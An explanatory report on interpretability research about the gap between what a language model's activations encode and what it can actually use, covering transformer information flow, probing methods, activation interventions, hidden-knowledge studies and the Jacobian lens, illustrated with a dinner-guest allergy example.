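# The gap between what a language model's activations contain and what the model can use in reasoning

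## What it means to hold information without being able to use it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. To make each prediction, it computes many vectors of numbers, called activations. Researchers have become fairly good at reading information out of these activations, but that information does not always affect what the model writes. A fact can be readable in the activations even when the model answers as if the fact were missing. Inspecting only the activations may therefore lead people to credit a model with abilities it lacks, but the activations also contain much that people would miss if they read only the answers.

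Part of the explanation is that nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which lets information travel along some routes but not others.

### How a transformer moves information

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It converts each token into a vector, which starts a running total at that token's position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

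The layers sit in a stack. Llama-3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 of them. Each layer does two jobs, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in order. An attention block fetches information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. At any one position, then:

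stream after layer *l* = stream after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

At the bottom of the stack, the stream encodes little more than the current token's identity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that by the top, a single fixed matrix can convert the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token (the sampled token), appends it to the text and repeats the process at the next position.

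Attention is the only mechanism inside the stack of layers that carries information from one position to another. Each layer computes three projections of the vector at every position: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes them in the usual way, with the query representing the information needed at a position, the key the information available there, and the value the content passed on. The attention block compares the current query with the keys of all positions so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector at the current position.

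Earlier keys and values never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that the cache for Llama-3-70B takes 327,680 bytes per token (a key and a value × 80 layers × 8 heads per layer × 128 numbers per head × 2 bytes per number). A text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes. The model writes each entry once and can read it at every later step, as long as the token stays within the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can attend to at once. The cache and the text itself are all that a standard transformer carries from one token to the next.

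### What a layer can read

Because of this design, a layer can read what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what higher layers computed there. This restriction explains many of the failures that researchers have found.

Attention in a given layer reads only the output of the layer just below, at the current position and all earlier ones. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out that this is odd during generation, because the model has already computed every layer for the previous tokens when it starts on a new one, yet its lower layers can't use the higher layers' results. Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. The model can process all positions in parallel, which would be impossible if layer 1 at position 101 had to wait for layer 80 at position 100.

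Suppose that in an 80-layer model, a useful conclusion first appears in the output of layer 60 at position 100. At every later position, layers 61 to 80 can read it from the cache, but layers 1 to 60 cannot, because it is stored only in the upper layers' keys and values and each layer reads only its own. Twenty layers may be enough to put the conclusion into words but too few for three more steps of reasoning that depend on it.

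A result computed in a late layer can return to the early layers only through the sampled token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels between positions: attention, which carries results upward, and the sampled token, which leaves the top of the stack and re-enters at the bottom of the next position. The second channel is very narrow. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the stream vector at a single position of Llama-3-70B consists of 8,192 numbers. The count alone doesn't determine how much usable information those numbers hold, but it is surely more than 17 bits. A model can get around this limit by writing more tokens. Once Llama-3-70B has written out a conclusion as a sentence, all 80 of its layers can work with it.

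*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives a small example of how being unable to use information can lead a model to a wrong answer. The prompt says that John goes fishing and walks over to the bank, then asks whether he can make an ATM transaction. Models of that time sometimes said yes. The proposed explanation is a race between layers: the question's tokens read from "bank" at a layer where the residual stream there did not yet encode a riverside, and anything the higher layers worked out afterwards came too late to affect the answer.

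The limitation is clearer in tasks that need many updates in a row. In 2020, Fan and colleagues gave tiny models a list of moves on a small grid and asked for the final location. Each update to the location pushes the result up by one layer, so a long list can need more layers than the model has. Their standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, against 100% for a modified one whose layers could all read a summary of every layer at earlier positions. Tirosh and colleagues found much the same in 2026 with successive shufflings of five objects. A two-layer transformer did no better than chance on 12 or more shuffles, even with eight times the training, while a two-layer model with an added feedback channel solved sequences of 12 every time.

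The restriction holds for the standard published transformer, but designers can lift it. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every part of the stack read deeper outputs from the previous position, and average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0% in a model of 4 billion parameters. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds a feedback path to already trained models. When Xiong and colleagues fed only one layer block's output back into the next position, a deep intermediate block worked better than the last one in both models they tried, so the intermediate layers held something useful that the final state passed on less well. The difference was small, and each measurement rests on one training run. It is unclear how widely commercial systems use such feedback, since the developers of the largest models publish little about their architecture.

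### Decodable, deployable and inert

Suppose someone is planning a dinner for eight with the help of a language model and mentions near the start that one guest, Ruth, is allergic to tree nuts. After a long discussion of chairs, wine and seating, the conversation turns to sauces. One option is romesco, a Spanish sauce that normally contains almonds or hazelnuts.

The model's knowledge of what goes into romesco comes from its weights, the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same in every conversation. Ruth's allergy comes from the context, since training could not have supplied it. That Ruth cannot eat the romesco is an intermediate, something nobody said and the model has to work out on the way to a good answer. The restriction on what layers can read affects intermediates most, because they are the only information here that has to be produced during the computation, so it matters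 when they appear.

Information is decodable if an outside method, such as a probe (a small classifier trained to read one property from activations), can recover it from a model's activations. The model may still not use that information. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for this distinction, after finding that models encoded the layout of a novel grid of words but mostly failed at tasks that depended on it. In the paper's terms, a representation is deployable for a particular context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert with respect to that context if it is decodable but plays no such role. It is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it, such as a later task.

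In the dinner example, a researcher finds Ruth's nut allergy in the activations at the sentence that mentions it, so the allergy is decodable. She then alters those activations to encode a shellfish allergy instead, and the user asks for a sauce. If the model recommends the same sauce with or without the alteration, and would have done so whatever Ruth was allergic to, the allergy was inert for that request. But if the user asks what Ruth is allergic to and the altered model answers "shellfish", the same representation is deployable for that question. Whether a representation is inert or deployable therefore depends on the context.

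The word "deployable" is a little misleading, because the definition requires that the representation does play a role in the response at hand, not just that the model could use it. Finding a representation inert in one test therefore shows only that the model did not use the information that time. To support the stronger claim that the model was unable to use it, a researcher has to try many contexts, including some that point directly to the information.

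### Three demands on the same fact

People ask quite different things of a model when they ask it to "remember" Ruth's allergy.

They may ask directly what Ruth is allergic to. This is the easy case because the question contains her name and the word "allergic", which attention can match to the earlier sentence, and that sentence states the answer explicitly.

A user may need a guest's allergy as a step in another task, such as choosing which of four sauces everyone at the table can eat. The question makes the guests' restrictions relevant without naming any. The model has to retrieve the allergy, retrieve the ingredients of a sauce such as romesco from its weights, and combine the two in an early enough layer for later layers to use the result in choosing a sauce. If that fails, the model can write out the steps, and the first layer can then process them as input.

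Or they may just ask for a romesco recipe for Saturday. A friend helping with the dinner would mention Ruth. The request gives no reason to check for allergies, so the model has to make the link itself, from the fact that Ruth will be at Saturday's dinner.

This last kind of failure is hard to see from outside. A wrong answer about Ruth's allergy is an obvious error, and so is a list of safe sauces that includes romesco, but a recipe that ignores the allergy may be perfect as a recipe. Asking the model about the allergy won't reveal the problem, because every such question is also a reminder. An annoyed user who writes back, "Didn't I tell you Ruth can't have nuts?", gives the model the same kind of reminder. If the model then apologises and repeats the allergy correctly, this shows only that it could use the information in reply to a message that named Ruth and nuts, which is much easier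 than using it in the recipe without a reminder.

A model's success in using information one way is weak evidence that it can use the same information in other ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likewise tests verbal report, internal reasoning and flexible use separately, and treats whether the same representations support all three as an empirical question.

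### Where information gets lost

Between Ruth's allergy and the recipe there are several points at which the information can drop out.

1. The activations may carry the allergy in a form that a probe can read but that the model cannot report or reason with.
2. The form may be fine and the location wrong, so that the allergy is encoded at positions or layers from which the answer does not draw.
3. The model may work out that romesco is unsafe for Ruth, but so high in the stack that too few layers remain to act on it.
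4. The sentence about Ruth may lie so far back in a long context that attention does not pick it out. It may even have left the context window altogether and survive only in an external store, such as a file of notes, which the model would have to search.
5. When the model reasons in writing, the allergy may be present in the activations and never make it into the written steps, or the steps may mention it and the final recipe ignore it.
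6. Every one of these stages may work on request, and the recipe still come out with almonds in it because nothing prompted the model to think of Ruth.

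## How presence and use are measured

To find out where Ruth's allergy is lost, a researcher has to measure separately whether the activations at a given point contain it and whether it affects what the model writes next. A probe tests whether the allergy is present. To test whether it has an effect, the researcher changes the activations and observes the output. The results of both methods are easy to misinterpret, and much of the disagreement about how much language models "know" without saying it is about how to interpret them.

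### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode that a guest has a nut allergy. She collects a few thousand short conversations about dinner parties. In half of them a guest has a nut allergy, and in the rest the guest has some other dietary restriction. She runs each conversation through the model and saves one activation, always at the same layer and the same point in the text, such as the last token of the sentence that introduces the guest. In Llama-3-70B, each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. She labels each list 1 if the guest has a nut allergy and 0 otherwise.

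She then sets some of the conversations aside and fits the probe on the others. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up and turns the total into a probability:

P(nut allergy) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w the weights, b the constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b, but not the language model, so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a small penalty on large weights. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the guest can't eat nuts.

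She runs the test on the conversations she set aside. She can report accuracy or the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen nut conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-nut conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on where she puts the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

If a researcher trains a probe at each of 80 layers and reports the best score, some of that score is luck, so she should choose the layer using separate data. If the test conversations use the same guests and phrasings as the training conversations, the probe can score well by recognising them.

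### What a high score leaves open

Suppose the probe reaches 97%. The sentence that introduces the guest probably contains the word "nuts", so the probe may only be detecting a recent word. Or the activations may fully represent the allergy, but in a direction that no later layer uses. The probe learned w from labels, but the model's own training may not have taught its later layers to use that direction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists as a standard criticism of probing that a probe can reveal features the model doesn't use for its task.

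A low score is also inconclusive, because the information may be at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

There is also the possibility that the probe has learned the task by itself. Activations preserve a great deal of the input, and a large enough classifier with enough examples can learn almost any labelling of that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag out of the same 45. "Dog" might count as a preposition every time it appeared. No one would expect a language model to encode that, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word goes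 with which tag. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags correctly and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but clearly lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word and look up its tag.

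These are old results on an old model, but researchers still use the method. Critics object to its assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. An activation that identifies the word already provides some of the information needed to look up its tag, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

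A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early positions worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes were using information besides position.

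Even a perfect control result shows only that information is present in the activations. A highly selective probe could still detect information that the model doesn't use.

### Usable information

The argument over how powerful a probe should be stems from a problem with the word "information". In classical information theory, encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, used this example to argue for a measure of information that depends on who is reading.

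Let V be the set of methods open to a reader, for example all linear probes. Let Y be the thing to predict and X the activation. Each method f assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its cost is the average of −log f(y), which is small when f gives the true value a high probability. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost that any method in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

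I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information is the drop in a reader's uncertainty about Y, measured as log loss, when it is given X. If half of all guests have nut allergies, guessing without the activation gives a loss of one bit per guest. A probe that is given the activation and always assigns 90% probability to the correct answer has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the activation holds about 0.85 bits of usable information for that probe.

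The same activation may hold usable information for one probe and none for another. Suppose that two numbers in an activation are each either +1 or −1, and that a guest has an allergy exactly when their signs match. The activation then fully determines whether the guest has an allergy, but it holds no usable information for a linear probe, because neither number is predictive alone. A probe with one hidden layer can recover the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding may hold a lot of information in total but little that is usable.

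Further computation can increase the usable information about Y, as decrypting a message does, even though it can never increase the classical information about Y. The layers of a language model do roughly the same thing. The activations contain Ruth's allergy and the ingredients of romesco, which together imply that she can't eat it, long before any single direction encodes that conclusion.

Whether an activation contains a piece of information depends on what is used to extract it. For the questions in this report, what matters is whether the rest of the model can extract it, meaning the later layers and the later positions that attend to this one. No one has a simple description of what those parts can extract, so researchers use linear probes as a stand-in. This is partly justified because attention begins with linear projections of the residual stream. But a linear probe can miss information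 that the feed-forward blocks are able to compute, and it can detect information along directions that no part of the model reads.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses the allergy, the researcher has to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes something. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, she can subtract whatever part of the activation lies along it:

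h′ = h − (w · h) w

Suppose a prompt says that Ruth is allergic to nuts, and a researcher ablates a direction associated with the allergy. If the model then stops avoiding nuts in its answer, something along that direction was necessary for the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still be using the information. It may hold a second copy of the allergy elsewhere, or the researcher may have intervened too late. Ablating the direction at layer 40 in the sentence about Ruth doesn't affect what later positions already read from that sentence at layer 20.

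Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher prepares two conversations that are identical except that Ruth is allergic to nuts in one and to shellfish in the other. She runs both, then copies an activation from the shellfish run into the nut run at the same layer and position. If the model now warns about prawns, the copied activation was enough to change its response. This doesn't show that the probe's direction caused the change, because the whole activation was copied, including everything else that differs between the runs at that point. If the conversations differ in more than the allergy, those differences could also explain the result.

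Swapping is a more specific test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to the directions that its Jacobian lens assigns to vocabulary tokens. The procedure measures how far an activation extends along two of these directions, exchanges the two amounts and writes the result back. Anything at right angles to both directions is unchanged. Swapping "nuts" and "shellfish" should change the allergy in the answer from nuts to shellfish and leave the rest of the answer the same. Crude damage to the model could easily remove the nut allergy from the answer, but would be unlikely to replace it with a shellfish allergy.

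None of these results shows that the researcher has found the only mechanism. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites work in which Niu and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and found mechanisms that each supported the same task but had little overlap.

### Two ways an intervention can mislead

An intervention can push an activation outside the range that the model normally produces. For example, if the coordinate for nut allergies is usually about 6 when a guest has one and about 4 when not, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value well below the usual one for "no allergy". If the answer gets worse, the cause may be the abnormal value rather than the loss of information about the allergy. Replacing the coordinate with its average, or with its value from another conversation, reduces this problem. Another check is to push the activation equally far in a random direction.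 If that does as much harm, the original result is weak evidence that the model was using the allergy information. These precautions can still fail because two ordinary values can make an abnormal combination.

The other fault is that an intervention can activate a pathway that is normally inactive. This is harder to spot because the output changes exactly as predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised the problem for patches that replace only one direction of an activation.

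Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for a nut allergy and −1 for a shellfish allergy, and no later layer reads it. A later layer does read the second coordinate, which is always 0 in normal use. A positive value there would make the model recommend prawns, and a negative value would make it warn against them. The nut conversation gives (1, 0) and the shellfish conversation gives (−1, 0). The researcher patches the nut run along the diagonal direction (1, 1), using the value from the shellfish run. The nut run's activation lies √2 farther along this diagonal than the shellfish run's, so the patch moves it back by √2, which subtracts 1 from both coordinates. The result is (0, −1). Because the second coordinate is now negative, the model warns against prawns.

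The patch converted a difference that the model ignores into a signal on a channel that it does not otherwise use, which makes the diagonal appear to carry the allergy. Patching either coordinate alone would have done nothing, and neither would copying the whole activation. When a partial patch has a larger effect than the complete one, the result may be misleading.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it could include explanations that both sides would consider sound. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply does not change the arithmetic above, but researchers still disagree about how often real models behave that way. They can test for it in their own cases by patching the parts and the whole separately.

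### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

The same methods work for facts that come from the weights. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model may encode the right answer to a question while writing a wrong one. They used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model had generated. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) considered this and similar work suggestive but incomplete, because most earlier studies had tested whether a probe could classify single statements as true or false. A model can encode doubt about a wrong answer without encoding the right one.

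Knowledge can be defined by comparing the scores a method gives to correct answers and plausible wrong answers to a question. The knowledge score K is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. The stricter K* equals 1 only if the correct answer scores higher in every pair. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal method reaches a clearly higher K than every external one.

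One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
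| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would write "BMW" about three times in four. When asked to judge each candidate, it did somewhat better. The probe ranked both correct answers highest but scored every candidate below 0.5, so as a true-or-false classifier it would have labeled them all false.

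The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled with high randomness. This was meant to stop the probe from learning only whether the model could answer questions on the topic, which would not help distinguish between answers to the same question.

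The probe reached a higher K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 generated answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

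This limits the gain from generating many answers and picking the best. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

Ranking an answer first is recognition, though, which is easier than recall. Some of the 9% may also be luck, because when a question has only a few distinct wrong answers, even random scoring has a decent chance of ranking the right answer first. The probe also had 2,000 labelled examples, while the external methods had none. The researchers kept the test facts out of its training, so it cannot have learned them there, but it could have learned something about what correct answers tend to look like.

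### How much of it is hidden

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, when tested on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

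Much of this apparently hidden knowledge also shows up in the model's own final scores for "yes" and "no". The margin between those scores, which can be computed without a probe or any training, reached 0.887. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but never low enough to produce a "no". Changing only the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, as did putting four worked examples in the prompt. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added little.

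A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is harder to dismiss. When models wrote conclusions instead of checking them, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names of companies and spouses in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but comparing probes with text features would be a sensible test there too.

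In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of a question, whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own. A probable reason is that the models succeeded and failed on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so a probe could do well by detecting how hard the question was. When the researchers kept only the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The model's activations therefore seem to contain some private information about factual recall, though much less than the probes' raw scores would suggest. The result doesn't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*, where the probe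 had to choose between answers to one question, so the question's difficulty was the same for all of them.

Researchers can also study the gap without examining a model's activations. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, the frontier models failed to recall 25–33%. Across the study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but did not directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe may be accessible with the right prompt.

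Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of another set. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would be counted as encoding 99% of facts and knowing 66%, even if it had no special difficulty with recall. Results on the same fact are surely correlated to some extent, so the real distortion is smaller. The comparison between common and rare facts is better evidence of a recall problem, because the same definitions apply to both. For frontier models, the difference in encoding was a few percentage points, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points.

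*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tried a smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. This corrected about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also correct, and 27–34% of the others. The hint gives away part of the answer, so some of those successes are probably guesses, but guessing doesn't obviously explain why the rate was about twice as high for the failures that reasoning could correct. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of what models know but don't express rarely check what the models saw in training. Without that check, it is hard to distinguish a fact that a model stored from one that it can infer.

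### One hundred facts

This example returns to facts from the context and uses invented numbers. A long conversation contains 100 facts about dinner guests, and a researcher tests each fact in four ways.

| Test | Facts that pass | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the fact from the activations | 90 | 10 |
| The model states the fact when asked | 75 | 15 |
| The model uses the fact as a step in another task | 50 | 25 |
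| The model uses the fact unasked | 30 | 20 |

For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that a fact that passes one test also passes every test above it. Real results would not always follow this pattern, since a model can state a fact that a linear probe misses.

Each drop reflects a different gap. The 10 facts missing from the first row may never have reached the activations, or may be there in a form that the probe cannot read. The next 15 are readable, but the model gets them wrong even when asked about them directly. The model answers direct questions about another 25 correctly, but fails when it has to work out which guest matters and combine the fact with other information. It uses the last 20 only when a task calls for them. A reminder would help with those 20 but not with the first 10. Reporting only that the model "has" 90 facts and "uses" 30 would combine three different kinds of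 failure into a single gap of 60.

The first number also depends on the probe. A probe with a hidden layer might recover 96 facts, while a linear probe tested on guests and phrasings that weren't in its training data might recover 78. The gap between the first two rows would then be 21 or 3, respectively, instead of 15, for the same model and the same conversation.

Guessing can also raise the probe's score. If the probe only has to classify whether or not a guest has a nut allergy, it can recover 80 facts, guess the other 20 and still score 90 on average. The question "What is Ruth allergic to?" is much harder to get right by guessing. Correcting for guessing changes the comparison from 90 against 75 to 80 against 75, which removes two thirds of the gap. The other three rows count what the model wrote, so the choice of probe doesn't affect them, although the wording of the questions can.

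## Which part of an activation can be reported and reasoned with

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the information a model can state and reason with has a recognisable form. If so, researchers could look for that form instead of testing one fact at a time. The team searched for directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. They concluded that the small part of an activation lying along those directions also carries the intermediate results that the model uses in reasoning.

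### The Jacobian lens

Suppose that one number in the activation at the word "Ruth" goes up slightly at layer 40. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at that position. Later positions attend to this one, so their final vectors change too. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final vector changes as one number in the layer-40 activation changes. Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to a model's training data, and averaged them for each layer:

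J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all positions t, all positions t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer residual stream at the same position or a later one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the researchers stopped one layer earlier because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

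Averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the conversation. If a user has just asked whether Ruth can eat the romesco, the activation for "nuts" may push the model towards "no". In a conversation about baking, it may push the model towards "almonds". Over a thousand prompts, these specific effects should largely average out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model mention nuts at some point.

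To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by the averaged table and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's fixed scoring matrix, norm is the rescaling that comes before it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces all the layers above ℓ with a single matrix, J_ℓ. It produces a ranked list of tokens that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in the activations at layer ℓ.

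Two older methods produce similar lists. The logit lens applies W_U directly to an intermediate activation, as if every layer stored information in the same format as the final layer. The tuned lens first applies a map trained separately for each layer to predict the model's final output. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unwritten intermediate step was Mars, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower layers. The tuned lens put "red" first from 38% of the way up the layers, and so mostly hid Mars.

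Across six sets of prompts with known intermediates, the J-lens recovered the intermediates more reliably than either alternative, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but this matters little because the method is meant to find concepts that the model isn't about to write.

The J-lens lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. From there to about 92% of the way up, they tend to name topics and intermediates, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token.

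### From the lens to the J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have numbers. With 100,000 J-lens vectors and only 8,192 numbers to match, some weighted sum of the vectors can reproduce any activation exactly. It would then mean nothing to say that an activation contains J-lens vectors, because every activation would. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, and no negative weights:

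h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

They usually set k to 25 or less, about the number of vectors they found active at once. A search procedure picks vectors and weights to bring their weighted sum as close to the activation as it can. This sum is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is the activation minus that sum. The J-space is the set of all such sums.

The J-space component is small. Even in the middle layers, it explains at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in activations than the same number of random directions would. If the paper is right, most of what a probe can find in an activation lies outside the part the model can report.

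### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant", as in the earlier example with "nuts" and "shellfish". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculated:

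c = V⁺h
h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the spider and ant vectors that together come closest to the activation. Measuring the activation against each vector separately would double-count anything the vectors share, and they probably overlap because spiders and ants are both small animals with many legs. The function σ swaps the two amounts. For example, if c is (5, 1), the swap subtracts four units of the spider vector and adds four units of the ant vector.

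After this swap, at every position in the prompt, the model's top answer was "6".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions, each with one intermediate result that the model didn't write down, and chose replacements at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

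The model used the animal before it had worked out the number. The researchers tested this because the spider vector might contain some "8", in which case swapping it would replace the answer directly. They also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier.

Swaps also worked on other kinds of intermediates. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese for "big", and the J-lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" as intermediates. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese for "long". When the model completed a couplet, the J-lens showed the rhyme word "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

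Each of these tests covers a single task, but a representation that the model can use flexibly has to work for several. The researchers therefore made the same swap, replacing France with China, in prompts about different facts. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, also reports that the currency changed to the yuan.

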